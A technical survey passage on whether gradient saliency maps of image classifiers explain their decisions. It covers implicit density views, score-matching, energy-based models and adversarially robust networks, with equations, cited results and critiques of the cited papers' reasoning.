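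Adding $g$ to the logits does change the density, multiplying it at each image by $e^{g(x)}$, apart from a new constant. Grathwohl and colleagues describe their method as using an extra degree of freedom that ordinary classifiers leave unused. Because of this freedom, the class probabilities do not constrain the density over images. Choosing $g=-\log Z$ makes $p_\theta(x)$ the same for every image, so random static is as probable as a photograph. Choosing $g=\log p_{\text{data}}-\log Z$ makes $p_\theta(x)$ equal to $p_{\text{data}}$, the true distribution of images. The classifier's decisions are identical in both cases. The logits can always be read as a density, but whether that density resembles the distribution of real images depends on the individual network.

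Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that an ordinary network's implicit density resembles the real distribution of images in each class, and that this resemblance produces the structure in the maps. They apply the same idea to Simonyan and colleagues' search for an image that maximises a class's logit. This search finds a peak of the implicit density, so the resulting image may reveal little about how the classifier separates one class from another. Deletion tests that record changes in a logit likewise measure a ratio of densities.

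### Fitting the implicit density to real images

To test the hypothesis, one needs a way to make the implicit density better or worse and then see what happens to the maps. Srinivas and Fleuret used score-matching, a method that Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005. It compares the gradients of two log-densities and so avoids the constant $K$:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\;\tfrac12\big\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x)-\nabla_x\log p_{\text{data}}(x)\big\|^2$$

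The gradient of the true log-density is unknown, but one can remove it. Expanding the square gives a term without $\theta$, which does not affect training, and a cross term, $-\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla\log p_\theta\cdot\nabla\log p_{\text{data}}]$. Since $p_{\text{data}}\nabla\log p_{\text{data}}=\nabla p_{\text{data}}$, integration by parts moves the derivative from the unknown density to the model. The result is

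$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\operatorname{trace}\big(\nabla_x^2\log p_\theta(x)\big)+\tfrac12\big\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x)\big\|^2\Big]+\text{const}$$

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its trace is the sum of the second derivatives with respect to each input value. Minimising $J$ makes the gradient small and the curvature negative at real images, which puts peaks of the density near them.

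For a class's implicit density, the logit $f_i$ takes the place of $\log p_\theta$. The remaining obstacle is the trace, which for a small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 terms. A standard estimate averages $v^{T}Hv$ over random vectors $v$, where $H$ is the Hessian, but it takes two backward passes for each vector. Srinivas and Fleuret found a cheaper one. For a small random change $v$ to the image,

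$$f_i(x+v)-f_i(x)\approx\nabla f_i(x)^{T}v+\tfrac12\,v^{T}Hv$$

If each entry of $v$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the gradient term averages to zero and the curvature term averages to $\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{trace}(H)$. The trace is therefore approximately

$$h(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[f_i(x+v)-f_i(x)\big]$$

and one extra forward pass per noise vector is enough to estimate it.

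Training on this quantity directly is unstable. The network can push the trace towards minus infinity by placing an infinitely sharp spike of density on each training image. Other researchers had dealt with this by adding noise to the images, which did not help here, so Srinivas and Fleuret penalised the square of the trace instead. The full loss for an image of class $i$ is

$$\ell_{\text{reg}}(x)=\ell_i(x)+\lambda\Big(h(x)+\tfrac12\|\nabla_x f_i(x)\|^2+\mu\,h(x)^2\Big)$$

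with $\lambda=10^{-3}$ and $\mu=10^{-4}$ in the main experiment. They also replaced every ReLU with softplus, a smooth version of it that gives the network non-zero second derivatives.

### Four networks compared

Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The first was a plain baseline, and the second used the score-matching loss. For the third, which they called anti-score-matched, they rewarded a larger Hessian trace, up to a limit, to spoil the implicit density. The fourth had only a penalty on the size of the logit-gradient.

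To judge the implicit densities, they started from random inputs and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise a class's logit. A separately trained classifier then labelled the resulting images. The GAN-test score, which other researchers had devised for image generators, is the percentage of these images that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Network | Test accuracy (%) | GAN-test (%) |
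|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Score-matched | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matched | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient-norm regularised | 76.60 | 80.07 |

None of the generated images looked realistic, but those from the score-matched and gradient-norm regularised networks were smoother and less noisy. The saliency maps from these two networks also looked clearest, while those from the anti-score-matched network looked noisiest.

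The researchers then tested the maps by deletion. They set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's mean value and recorded how many images the network still classified correctly. The score-matched and gradient-norm regularised networks kept the most accuracy, and the anti-score-matched network kept the least. Because some networks might tolerate damaged images better than others, the researchers also tested the baseline network alone, using the gradients of each of the four networks to choose which pixels to replace. The gradients ranked in the same order, and did so again on CIFAR-10.

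That experiment deals with the problem of tolerance, but oddly, the gradients of two other networks were a better guide than the baseline's own gradients to which pixels the baseline didn't need. The most likely reason is that the regularised networks' maps separate object from background more cleanly, and deleting background does little harm to any classifier trained on these photographs. Such maps are useful for finding where in a picture the evidence for a label lies, but they are much weaker evidence about what the baseline computes, since the baseline played no part in producing them.

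In a poster on the work, Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that the structure of the maps depends on $p(x|y)$ and not on $p(y|x)$. Their experiments do not separate the two, because every penalty also changed the classifier's decisions, as the accuracies show. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) later applied score-matching to bird photographs with misleading backgrounds. Accuracy on the hardest group of images fell from 62.9 to 58.2 per cent, so the penalty affected how the network classified and not just its implicit density. A cleaner test would freeze a trained classifier and fit only a term $g(x)$ added to every logit, which could improve or worsen the density without changing any class probability.

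### Density or smoothness

The gradient-norm result fits the hypothesis poorly. The penalty $\tfrac12\|\nabla f_i\|^2$ is already one part of the score-matching loss, so this network was essentially trained with score-matching without the curvature term, yet it scored seven points higher on the GAN-test. On its own, the penalty only pushes the logit to be flat around the training images, and a constant function would satisfy it perfectly while describing no density of interest.

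Srinivas and Fleuret call the result surprising and infer that such networks learn a density without explicit training for it. Smoothness is a simpler explanation. If the logit changes gradually, gradient ascent from a random input produces a smoother picture, which another classifier may recognise more easily. A smooth gradient also tends to rank neighbouring pixels alike, so a deletion test removes whole patches of background instead of scattered dots. Smoothness could therefore produce both clean maps and recognisable samples without either causing the other. Networks trained to resist small perturbations also have cleaner maps, and Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that score-matching and this training have similar effects.

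The comparison is less clear in an appendix to their work, which covers 20 score-matched networks trained with different values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$. The best reached 85.64 on the GAN-test with an accuracy of 75.37 per cent, and one other also beat the gradient-norm network's 80.07, so gradient-norm regularisation is not always better. But seven of the 20 scored below the unregularised baseline, and small changes in the settings changed the score a lot. With $\lambda=10^{-3}$, for instance, raising $\mu$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ lowered the score from 73.39 to 40.72. One would expect steadier results if score-matching reliably improved the implicit density and the GAN-test reliably measured that improvement.

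A further finding concerns the ordinary network, whose maps the hypothesis is supposed to explain. Although no one can compute the implicit density of an image, the constant cancels in the ratio between an image and a noisy copy:

$$\frac{p_\theta(x+\eta\mid y=i)}{p_\theta(x\mid y=i)}=\exp\big(f_i(x+\eta)-f_i(x)\big)$$

Srinivas and Fleuret averaged this ratio over the dataset for random noise $\eta$ of various strengths. The baseline assigned higher density to the noisy copies than to the real photographs. A good model of photographs would do the opposite, because noise makes an image less like a photograph. The score-matched and gradient-norm regularised networks did better.

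One could defend the hypothesis by supposing that the baseline's density is accurate for changes that turn one natural image into another, and wrong only for static. The experiment does not rule this out, because nearly all random noise produces static rather than another natural image. It would also fit the look of raw maps, which show an outline of the object among scattered specks. But it needs separate evidence, and Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training should align the implicit density with real images at all. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, may keep gradients small as a side effect.

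### Whether trained networks contain a shift

Lerma and Lucas put a shift into their network by hand, so their work doesn't show whether training would produce one. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that a shift leaves the loss unchanged, so training creates no pressure towards any systematic relation between an image's features and a shift in its logits. By the same reasoning, training creates no pressure to remove a shift that is already present.

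How much of one remains depends on the last layer, which computes each logit as $f_j(x)=w_j^{T}h(x)+b_j$, where $h(x)$ is the output of the previous layer. For an image with correct label $i$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $w_j$ is $p_j\,h(x)$ for a wrong class and $(p_i-1)\,h(x)$ for the correct one. The predicted probabilities $p_j$ add up to 1, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent can therefore change the individual $w_j$ but not their sum. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this as one of several conservation laws of training, each following from a symmetry of the loss.

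The mean logit is $\bar f(x)=\bar w^{T}h(x)+\bar b$, where $\bar w$ and $\bar b$ are averages over the classes. The weights $\bar w$ are thus left over from the random initial weights. With 100 classes and independent initial weights, averaging makes $\bar w$ about a tenth the size of a typical $w_j$. Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all weights a little at every step, reduces $\bar w$ further because the loss doesn't counteract the shrinkage. Training usually enlarges the differences between the $w_j$.

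This suggests that in many ordinary classifiers the gradient of the mean logit is a small part of the logit-gradient, and that the class probabilities come close to determining the map after all. The argument is based on the algebra of the last layer, and Kunin and colleagues did not examine saliency maps. It does not cover networks trained with Adam, a popular algorithm that scales the step for each weight separately and so does not preserve the sum. It also does not cover networks with a penalty on the logit-gradient itself, such as the score-matched ones, because that penalty depends on the shift, and training can therefore change the shift. For this reason, the gradient of the mean logit may be a larger part of the logit-gradient in Srinivas and Fleuret's regularised networks than in ordinary ones.

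Yang and colleagues studied $\nabla\log Z$ in networks trained on images that pair a handwritten digit with a meaningless block. They used Integrated Gradients to measure how much of the attribution fell on the block. The figure was 3.657 for an ordinary network, 3.461 when training penalised the logit-gradient, and 2.259 when it penalised $\nabla\log Z$. The gradient of $\log Z$ is evidently not negligible, and at least part of the attribution to irrelevant places is associated with it. But $\log Z$ also contains information that the class probabilities determine, and penalising its gradient reduced accuracy from 99.12 to 93.05 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment how much of $\nabla\log Z$ was an arbitrary shift.

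### Classifiers trained as density models

Grathwohl and colleagues wrote that a generative model is hidden in every standard classifier, but their results come from networks that they also trained as generative models. Their joint energy-based model, or JEM, is trained to minimise the cross-entropy and maximise $\log p_\theta(x)$ for the training images. To maximise $\log p_\theta(x)$, training raises $\log Z$ at real images and lowers it at images that the model generates. The model generates these images by following $\nabla\log Z$ in small steps, with some noise added at each step.

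On CIFAR-10, JEM classified 92.9 per cent of test images correctly, against 95.8 per cent for a standard network of similar design. Its generated images were comparable in quality to those of some dedicated image generators of the time. They had a Fréchet inception distance of 38.4, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. A classifier's logits can therefore define a usable density over images. But JEM needed a separate training objective to learn that density, so its results aren't evidence that ordinary training produces one.

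Even with that objective, the density is fragile. Knopov (2026) repeated the experiment in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* and obtained nearly the same accuracy, 92.88 per cent, but a worse distance, 44.46. All four training runs collapsed between epochs 115 and 132, an epoch being one pass through the training images. In one run, at five of the seven points where Knopov checked, the network assigned a higher average density to photographs of house numbers, which it had never seen in training, than to CIFAR-10 images.

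The house-number result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because other deep generative models, including some that produce good images, make the same mistake. Researchers have also moved beyond the original method. Knopov cites a more recent one that generates images differently and reduces the distance to about 9.

*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary classifiers with JEMs. It measures energy, which is the negative log-density up to a constant, for CIFAR-10 images and for copies altered slightly to fool the network. The average difference was 10.18 for a standard classifier and 5.93 for a JEM. These differences correspond to density ratios of roughly 26,000 and 380, for changes that a person would barely notice. The standard network's implicit density is thus much more jagged than that of a network trained to model density. However, the energy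 plotted in the paper is the negative of a label's logit. An attack on that label tends to lower the logit, so the figures reflect both how easy the network is to fool and how well it models images.

The most direct evidence on saliency maps suggests that a better density improves them only up to a point. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, trained eleven JEMs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and varied the weight on density modelling from 0 to 1. They compared the networks' attribution maps with maps of the regions people had marked as informative for recognising each object. Agreement was highest at a weight of 0.3 and lower at both ends. With no density training the maps were diffuse and fragmented, as Srinivas and Fleuret would predict, but with too much they lost their focus on the parts that identify the object.

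That decline makes sense if a density has to account for everything in an image, including parts that do not help to tell the classes apart. The study is limited as evidence about ordinary saliency maps because Chang Ortega and colleagues differentiated the energy rather than a class's logit. Their networks also worked on a compressed form of the images, so they had to project the gradient back to pixels through a separate decoder. Finally, they measured the maps' agreement with people, which shows how plausible the maps are but not how faithful they are to each network.

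Some recent work uses the density gradient of an ordinary classifier but does not rely on it directly. *Repurposing a Speech Classifier for Guided Diffusion-Based Speech Generation* (2026) describes a system that generates speech with the help of a frozen classifier. The generator needs the gradient of the log-density, and the classifier's logits provide a formula for it. However, the system takes gradients of this kind at the classifier's internal activations and feeds them into another network, which is trained to produce the gradient the generator uses.

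## The view that gradients become explanatory in robust networks

Srinivas and Fleuret obtained cleaner saliency maps by changing how they trained the network, without changing how they computed the gradient. Other researchers had already seen the same effect in robust networks, which are trained both to classify images and to resist small changes to them. This work led to the view that raw maps look noisy because standard networks respond to patterns people cannot see, and that removing those responses through training should leave a gradient that highlights what matters for the label.

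### How robust training works

Adversarial training, the most common method, replaces each training image with the worst version of it that an attacker could make:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell_y(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $y$ is the correct label, and $\varepsilon$, the budget, limits the size of the change $\delta$. Projected gradient descent finds $\delta$ by taking several small steps that raise the loss, moving the image back inside the permitted range after each one. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. An $\ell_\infty$ attack may change every pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$, while an $\ell_2$ attack limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to $\varepsilon$.

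A second method is gradient-norm regularisation, the penalty on large gradients that Srinivas and Fleuret also used. A third, randomised smoothing, averages the network's output over noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\,[f(x+\eta)],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

The label given by this average is guaranteed to stay the same within a certain distance of $x$. Because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, a SmoothGrad map of $f$ is the plain gradient of $\hat f$. The map describes the smoothed network exactly, but that network can make different decisions from the original.

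Robust training does not remove the problem of shifted logits. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses robust classifiers to guide images towards a chosen class, states that their gradients are hard to alter arbitrarily because the attack in the training loss depends on them. This is true of the loss gradient, which $p(y|x)$ determines even without robust training. But a shift common to all the logits cancels in the loss on attacked images as well as on the originals, so the attack does not constrain the shift.

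### Gradients that look like the object

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object. The only processing before display was to rescale the values and clip the extreme ones. They judged the pictures by eye and called their experiments exploratory.

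They also followed the gradient much further than the training attacks had, to an $\ell_2$ distance of 40 instead of 1 on Restricted ImageNet. This produced a noisy copy of the original photograph with a standard network, but with a robust network the result often looked like a member of another class.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that perceptually aligned gradients also occur in a smoothed 50-layer network for ImageNet, so they are not unique to adversarial training. With strong smoothing, changing an image along the gradient tended to produce a single object of the target class, while with weak smoothing it tended to scatter features of that class across the image. Even the better images often lacked overall coherence; for example, one synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes.

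Kaur and colleagues generated more convincing images by raising the target class's logit than by lowering the cross-entropy. This counts somewhat against taking a gradient's resemblance to the object as a sign that it explains the decision, because the cross-entropy gradient depends on the class probabilities, while the logit gradient does not. The result fits better with the view that logits encode a rough model of what each class looks like.

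Conversely, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that training networks to have gradients that match human perception made them significantly more resistant to attack.

Tsipras and colleagues offer an explanation based on the features that each kind of training favours. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One strong feature $x_1$ equals the label 95 per cent of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features is random, with mean $0.04y$ and variance 1. A classifier that averages the weak features is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.08 can reverse their means and make the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95 per cent of the time, with or without this attack. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on such data, a standard linear classifier relies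 mainly on the weak features, while adversarial training puts all the weight on $x_1$.

The averaging classifier's gradient is small and spread evenly over 10,000 features, while the robust classifier's gradient is concentrated on a single feature, $x_1$. Both gradients are exact. The robust classifier's gradient is easier to read, but it would be a completely wrong account of the averaging classifier, which ignores $x_1$.

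Real robust networks may rely less on what people see than the pictures suggest. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. For each class, it started from random noise and followed the gradient of the class's log-probability until the network gave that class a probability above 0.9. With a network that classified 43.21 per cent of images correctly under attack, this produced no recognisable pictures. With one that classified 71.07 per cent correctly, it produced recognisable pictures for only a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer.

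Salvatore and colleagues also estimated the number of independent directions in which images can vary while a network still confidently assigns them to one class. They found about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard network and about 250 for the most robust ones, compared with about 10 for real photographs. Robust networks therefore still accept many images that mean nothing to a person. Tsipras and colleagues started from photographs, and Kaur and colleagues started from photographs or random images with the statistics of the class, so some of the likeness in their results may come from the starting point.

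### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, try to explain the effect with geometry. They assume that natural images lie on a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. At an image $x$, a matrix $P_x$ projects any change to the image onto the directions along this surface. Random noise $u$ then has an on-manifold part, $P_xu$, and an off-manifold part, $u_{\text{off}}=u-P_xu$.

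A function $f$ is off-manifold robust to degree $\rho_1$ if off-manifold noise accounts for at most that share of its response to noise in general:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2}\le\rho_1$$

Its gradient is aligned with the manifold to degree $\rho_2$ if at most that share of the gradient's squared length points off the manifold:

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\le\rho_2$$

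Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two ratios become equal as the noise becomes very small. The proof replaces $f(x+u)-f(x)$ with $\nabla f(x)^Tu$. For noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average square of this product is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. For the off-manifold part it is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f-P_x\nabla f\|^2$, and $\sigma^2$ cancels in the ratio. Suppose an image has two pixels, and natural images always have equal values in both. A gradient of $(3,1)$ then splits into $(2,2)$ along the manifold and $(1,-1)$ off it, so both ratios are $2/10$.

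The theorem holds for any differentiable function, however it was trained. It relates how gradients look to how the model responds to noise, but it does not explain why robust training should favour some directions over others, since the usual methods treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the classification loss. A gradient penalty splits into one term for directions along the manifold of natural images and another for directions off it. The output must change along the manifold to tell natural images apart, so shrinking the on-manifold term conflicts with accuracy, whereas training can shrink the off-manifold term without reducing accuracy. They acknowledge that this argument is not a proof.

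### Signal and distractor

A gradient along the data manifold could still highlight the background of a photograph, since changing the background from grass to sand also turns one natural image into another. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide each image into a signal and a distractor, using a mask $m(x)$ that marks each signal pixel 1 and each distractor pixel 0. They choose the mask with the fewest 1s for which the distractor has the same distribution in every class. If a classifier must tell cats from dogs, and both animals appear equally often against each background, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor.

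Their second theorem concerns the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible for someone who knows the true distribution of images in each class. According to the theorem, its gradients lie on the signal manifold, meaning that they are zero at distractor pixels. The proof begins with the gradient of its log-probability:

$$\nabla\log p(y=i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid y=i)-\sum_j p(y=j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid y=j)$$

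At the distractor pixels, every class's density has the same gradient, $d(x)$. The probabilities add up to 1, so the right-hand side is $d(x)-d(x)=0$.

This step needs a stronger assumption than the definition provides. The proof works if the distractor also adds no information about the label once the signal is known. Suppose instead that the label depends on whether two pixels have the same colour, and each pixel alone is equally likely to be black or white in either class. Either pixel then counts as a distractor under the definition, because its own distribution does not depend on the label. But the best classifier needs both pixels, and by symmetry its gradient is equally large at both. The added assumption is plausible for a cat in front of a wall, but it fails when the evidence lies in a relation between parts of the image.

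More important for saliency maps, the cancellation occurs in the gradient of the log-probability. If a classifier's logit equals $\log p(x\mid y=i)$, as in the density view, the logit's gradient at a distractor pixel is $d(x)$, and nothing cancels it. Even a Bayes-optimal classifier can therefore have an ordinary saliency map that highlights the background.

### Measuring likeness to a density

No one has a Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs, so Srinivas and colleagues compared robust networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the model's denoised version of $x$, then $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$ estimates the gradient of the log-density of images. They chose the noise level $\sigma$ in advance so that this estimate looked best. They compared it with a classifier's gradient using LPIPS, which measures how differently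 a separate network responds to two pictures and agrees well with human judgements of similarity.

On CIFAR-10, they trained 18-layer networks with several robust training methods, each at many strengths. They also trained an autoencoder, which compresses an image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it, and used it to estimate 128 on-manifold directions at each image. Then they measured how much each classifier's output changed under on-manifold and off-manifold noise of equal length.

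The results fell into three regimes. Weakly robust networks were accurate but more sensitive off the manifold than along it, and their gradients looked noisy. As robustness increased, sensitivity off the manifold fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant, and the gradients became more similar to the diffusion model's. Srinivas and colleagues call this regime Bayes-aligned. Excessively robust networks became insensitive along the manifold too, their accuracy dropped steeply, and their gradients became less similar to the diffusion model's. This similarity also rose with robustness on ImageNet, and it rose and then fell on a version of ImageNet with 64×64-pixel images.

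The pattern recurs across different training methods, which is good evidence that the gradient's direction matters and not just its size. But moving from the weak to the Bayes-aligned regime is a smaller step than it sounds. The autoencoder provides 128 on-manifold directions out of 3,072. If the network responds equally to noise of equal length on and off the manifold, about 96 per cent of the gradient's squared length still lies off it, because there are far more directions off the manifold than on it. For even half to lie on the manifold, the typical off-manifold response must be nearly five times smaller than the on-manifold one.

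The comparison with a diffusion model also doesn't test the second theorem. A diffusion model represents whole images, including their backgrounds, so a saliency map can closely resemble its gradient while highlighting distractors. Srinivas and colleagues justify the substitute by saying that both gradients lie on the same data manifold, but the theorem is about the narrower signal manifold.

They also used logit-gradients, although the theorem's proof is for log-probabilities. For the main CIFAR-10 results, they compared the sum of all ten classes' logit-gradients with the density gradient of images in general. This sum is ten times the gradient of the mean logit, which is the part of a logit-gradient that the class probabilities do not determine. Using only the predicted class gave the same pattern, so the finding does not depend on this choice. Still, the result for the sum means that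 a gradient can closely resemble an object and carry no information about which class the network prefers.

A smaller experiment directly compared how networks respond to the signal and the distractor. Each image contained a handwritten digit and, above or below it, the letter A, which was the same in every image and so gave no information about the digit. The standard network responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This is the most relevant evidence for the view, because the researchers knew which part of the image mattered.

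Real photographs rarely divide neatly into signal and distractor. Srinivas and colleagues point out that some tasks have no distractor. In ordinary digit recognition, the whole digit is informative and the rest is blank. When there are many varied classes, the background may also correlate with the label, as it would if a dataset mixed ordinary scenes with pictures of deep space. In such cases, even the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier need not single out a few important pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so the theory may apply least well to the kind of classifier that people most often use saliency maps to explain.

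### Why some robust networks have sparse maps

Robust networks' maps often have a few bright pixels on an almost black background. The mathematics of $\ell_\infty$ attacks suggests a reason. To first order, the worst change of up to $\varepsilon$ per pixel value raises the loss by

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\nabla\ell^{T}\delta=\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|_1$$

where $\|\nabla\ell\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute derivatives. Adversarial training thus acts roughly like a penalty on that sum. Such a penalty pushes a small derivative towards zero as hard as a large one, whereas a penalty on squares hardly touches the small ones.

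Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turn this idea into a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They let the numbers of training images and hidden units grow without limit, while the attack budget and the weight decay shrink to zero at matching rates. With $n$ images, for example, one can take $n$ hidden units and set both the budget and the weight decay to $n^{-1/3}$. The trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, then approach a function that minimises

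$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,\mu(x)\,dx+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

among all those with the lowest possible expected loss. Here $\mu$ is the density of the images, $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the weights of a network have to be to represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. Robust training thus works as a tie-breaker. Where several classifiers are equally good, it favours one whose gradients have a small absolute sum.

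The theorem covers a training objective that matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses, not including cross-entropy. It also requires images to have positive density throughout the region of pixel space under study. Srinivas and colleagues instead assume that images occupy a thin surface within that space, so one cannot simply combine the two theories into a single account of robust gradients.

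Lunk and colleagues add that the penalty favours two kinds of sparsity. For images near the decision boundary, a few pixels should have large derivatives and the rest should have derivatives near zero. For many other images, the whole gradient should be near zero. The saliency maps for these images would be blank, which is the saturation problem again.

In experiments with an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, larger attack budgets in training gave gradients with a smaller absolute sum and more values below a fixed threshold. Even small budgets, which barely affected accuracy, had this effect. A fixed threshold favours any network with small gradients, however, so Lunk and colleagues also used a measure that ignores overall size. For a gradient $v$ with $d$ entries, its Hoyer sparsity is

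$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

which is 0 if all entries are equally large and 1 if only one is non-zero. For networks with one hidden layer that told frogs from ships, it was about 0.12 after standard training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective in the theorem.

The increase is real, but these gradients are far from sparse in the everyday sense of being mostly zeros. For comparison, a vector of 3,072 independent draws from a normal distribution has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21. In the ImageNet networks, too, most derivatives were close to zero but very few were exactly zero.

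Training against $\ell_2$ attacks did not raise Hoyer sparsity, and stronger attacks slightly lowered it. This agrees with the theorem, since $\ell_2$ training corresponds to a penalty on the gradient's Euclidean length. Yet the CIFAR-10 networks that Srinivas and colleagues trained against $\ell_2$ attacks had gradients that resembled the object. Sparsity and resemblance to the object are therefore separate properties, and a theory of sparse maps doesn't explain why robust maps look sensible.

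### Clearer maps and more trust

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, tried to improve robust networks' maps further by smoothing the network's internal responses. They applied a small Gaussian blur to the responses from the first block of layers, recombined the blurred responses with learned weights, and added the result to the original responses. They compared standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with this smoothing on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

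The Gini index measures the map's sparsity, from 0 for an even map to 1 for a single bright pixel. The instability score compares the change in the map with the change in the logits for nearby images that receive the same label, and lower scores are better. The figures below are for the plain logit-gradient.

| Dataset | Measure | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
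| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Instability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Accuracy (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training made the maps much sparser on the two sets of small images but hardly changed them on ImageNette. It also made them less stable by this score, and smoothing undid only part of that, almost none of it on CIFAR-10. The score may overstate this instability in robust networks because it divides by the change in the logits, which robust training tends to reduce, and by the map's own values, which are close to zero in a sparse map. When Bhusal and colleagues added noise to images and compared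 the maps before and after, the robust networks' maps were more stable.

They then showed plain-gradient maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without revealing which network each map came from. The students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the map was sufficient to understand the decision. Their ratings averaged 2.08 for the standard networks, 2.99 for the adversarially trained ones and 3.33 with smoothing. They also rated how much they agreed that they trusted the classification, and those ratings averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order.

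The students thus placed more trust in networks that were about ten percentage points less accurate on these two datasets. Adversarial training changed the plain gradient's score on a pixel-removal test of faithfulness by at most 0.03 on any dataset. In this study, plausibility rose without a comparable rise in measured faithfulness.

An example from Lunk and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They computed maps for the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" logits on a photograph of a hummingbird. The standard network gave unstructured noise, and the robust networks gave sparser maps with visible structure. If a tidy map appears for a class that has nothing to do with the picture, its tidiness cannot be evidence that the network's label is based on good reasons. The gradient of the tennis-ball logit may well still correctly describe how that logit responds to the picture.

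### The price of switching networks

A clear map of a robust network explains only that network. Robust training changes which features a network uses, so the map does little to explain why a standard classifier trained on the same scans labelled one as cancerous, even if both networks give the same label. In a simple test on handwritten fives and sevens, Tsipras and colleagues found that a standard linear classifier gave weight even to pixels very weakly related to the label. The adversarially trained classifier used only a small number of strongly related pixels, and the absolute values of its weights summed to 13.69, compared with 41.08 for the standard classifier.

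Using the robust network itself to classify images avoids the mismatch, because its gradient is then the right one to read. But robust networks are less accurate. On CIFAR-10, Tsipras and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92.20 per cent for a standard network, compared with 89.64 per cent after adversarial training with a budget of 2/255 per pixel value, 86.54 per cent with 4/255 and 79.57 per cent with 8/255.

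Better methods have since narrowed the accuracy gap between robust and standard networks but have not closed it. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with standard ones of the same or a similar design. Its robust CIFAR-10 networks classify between 82 and 94 per cent of unaltered images correctly. On ImageNet the range is 50 to 84 per cent, and robust networks remain substantially less accurate than standard ones of matching design.

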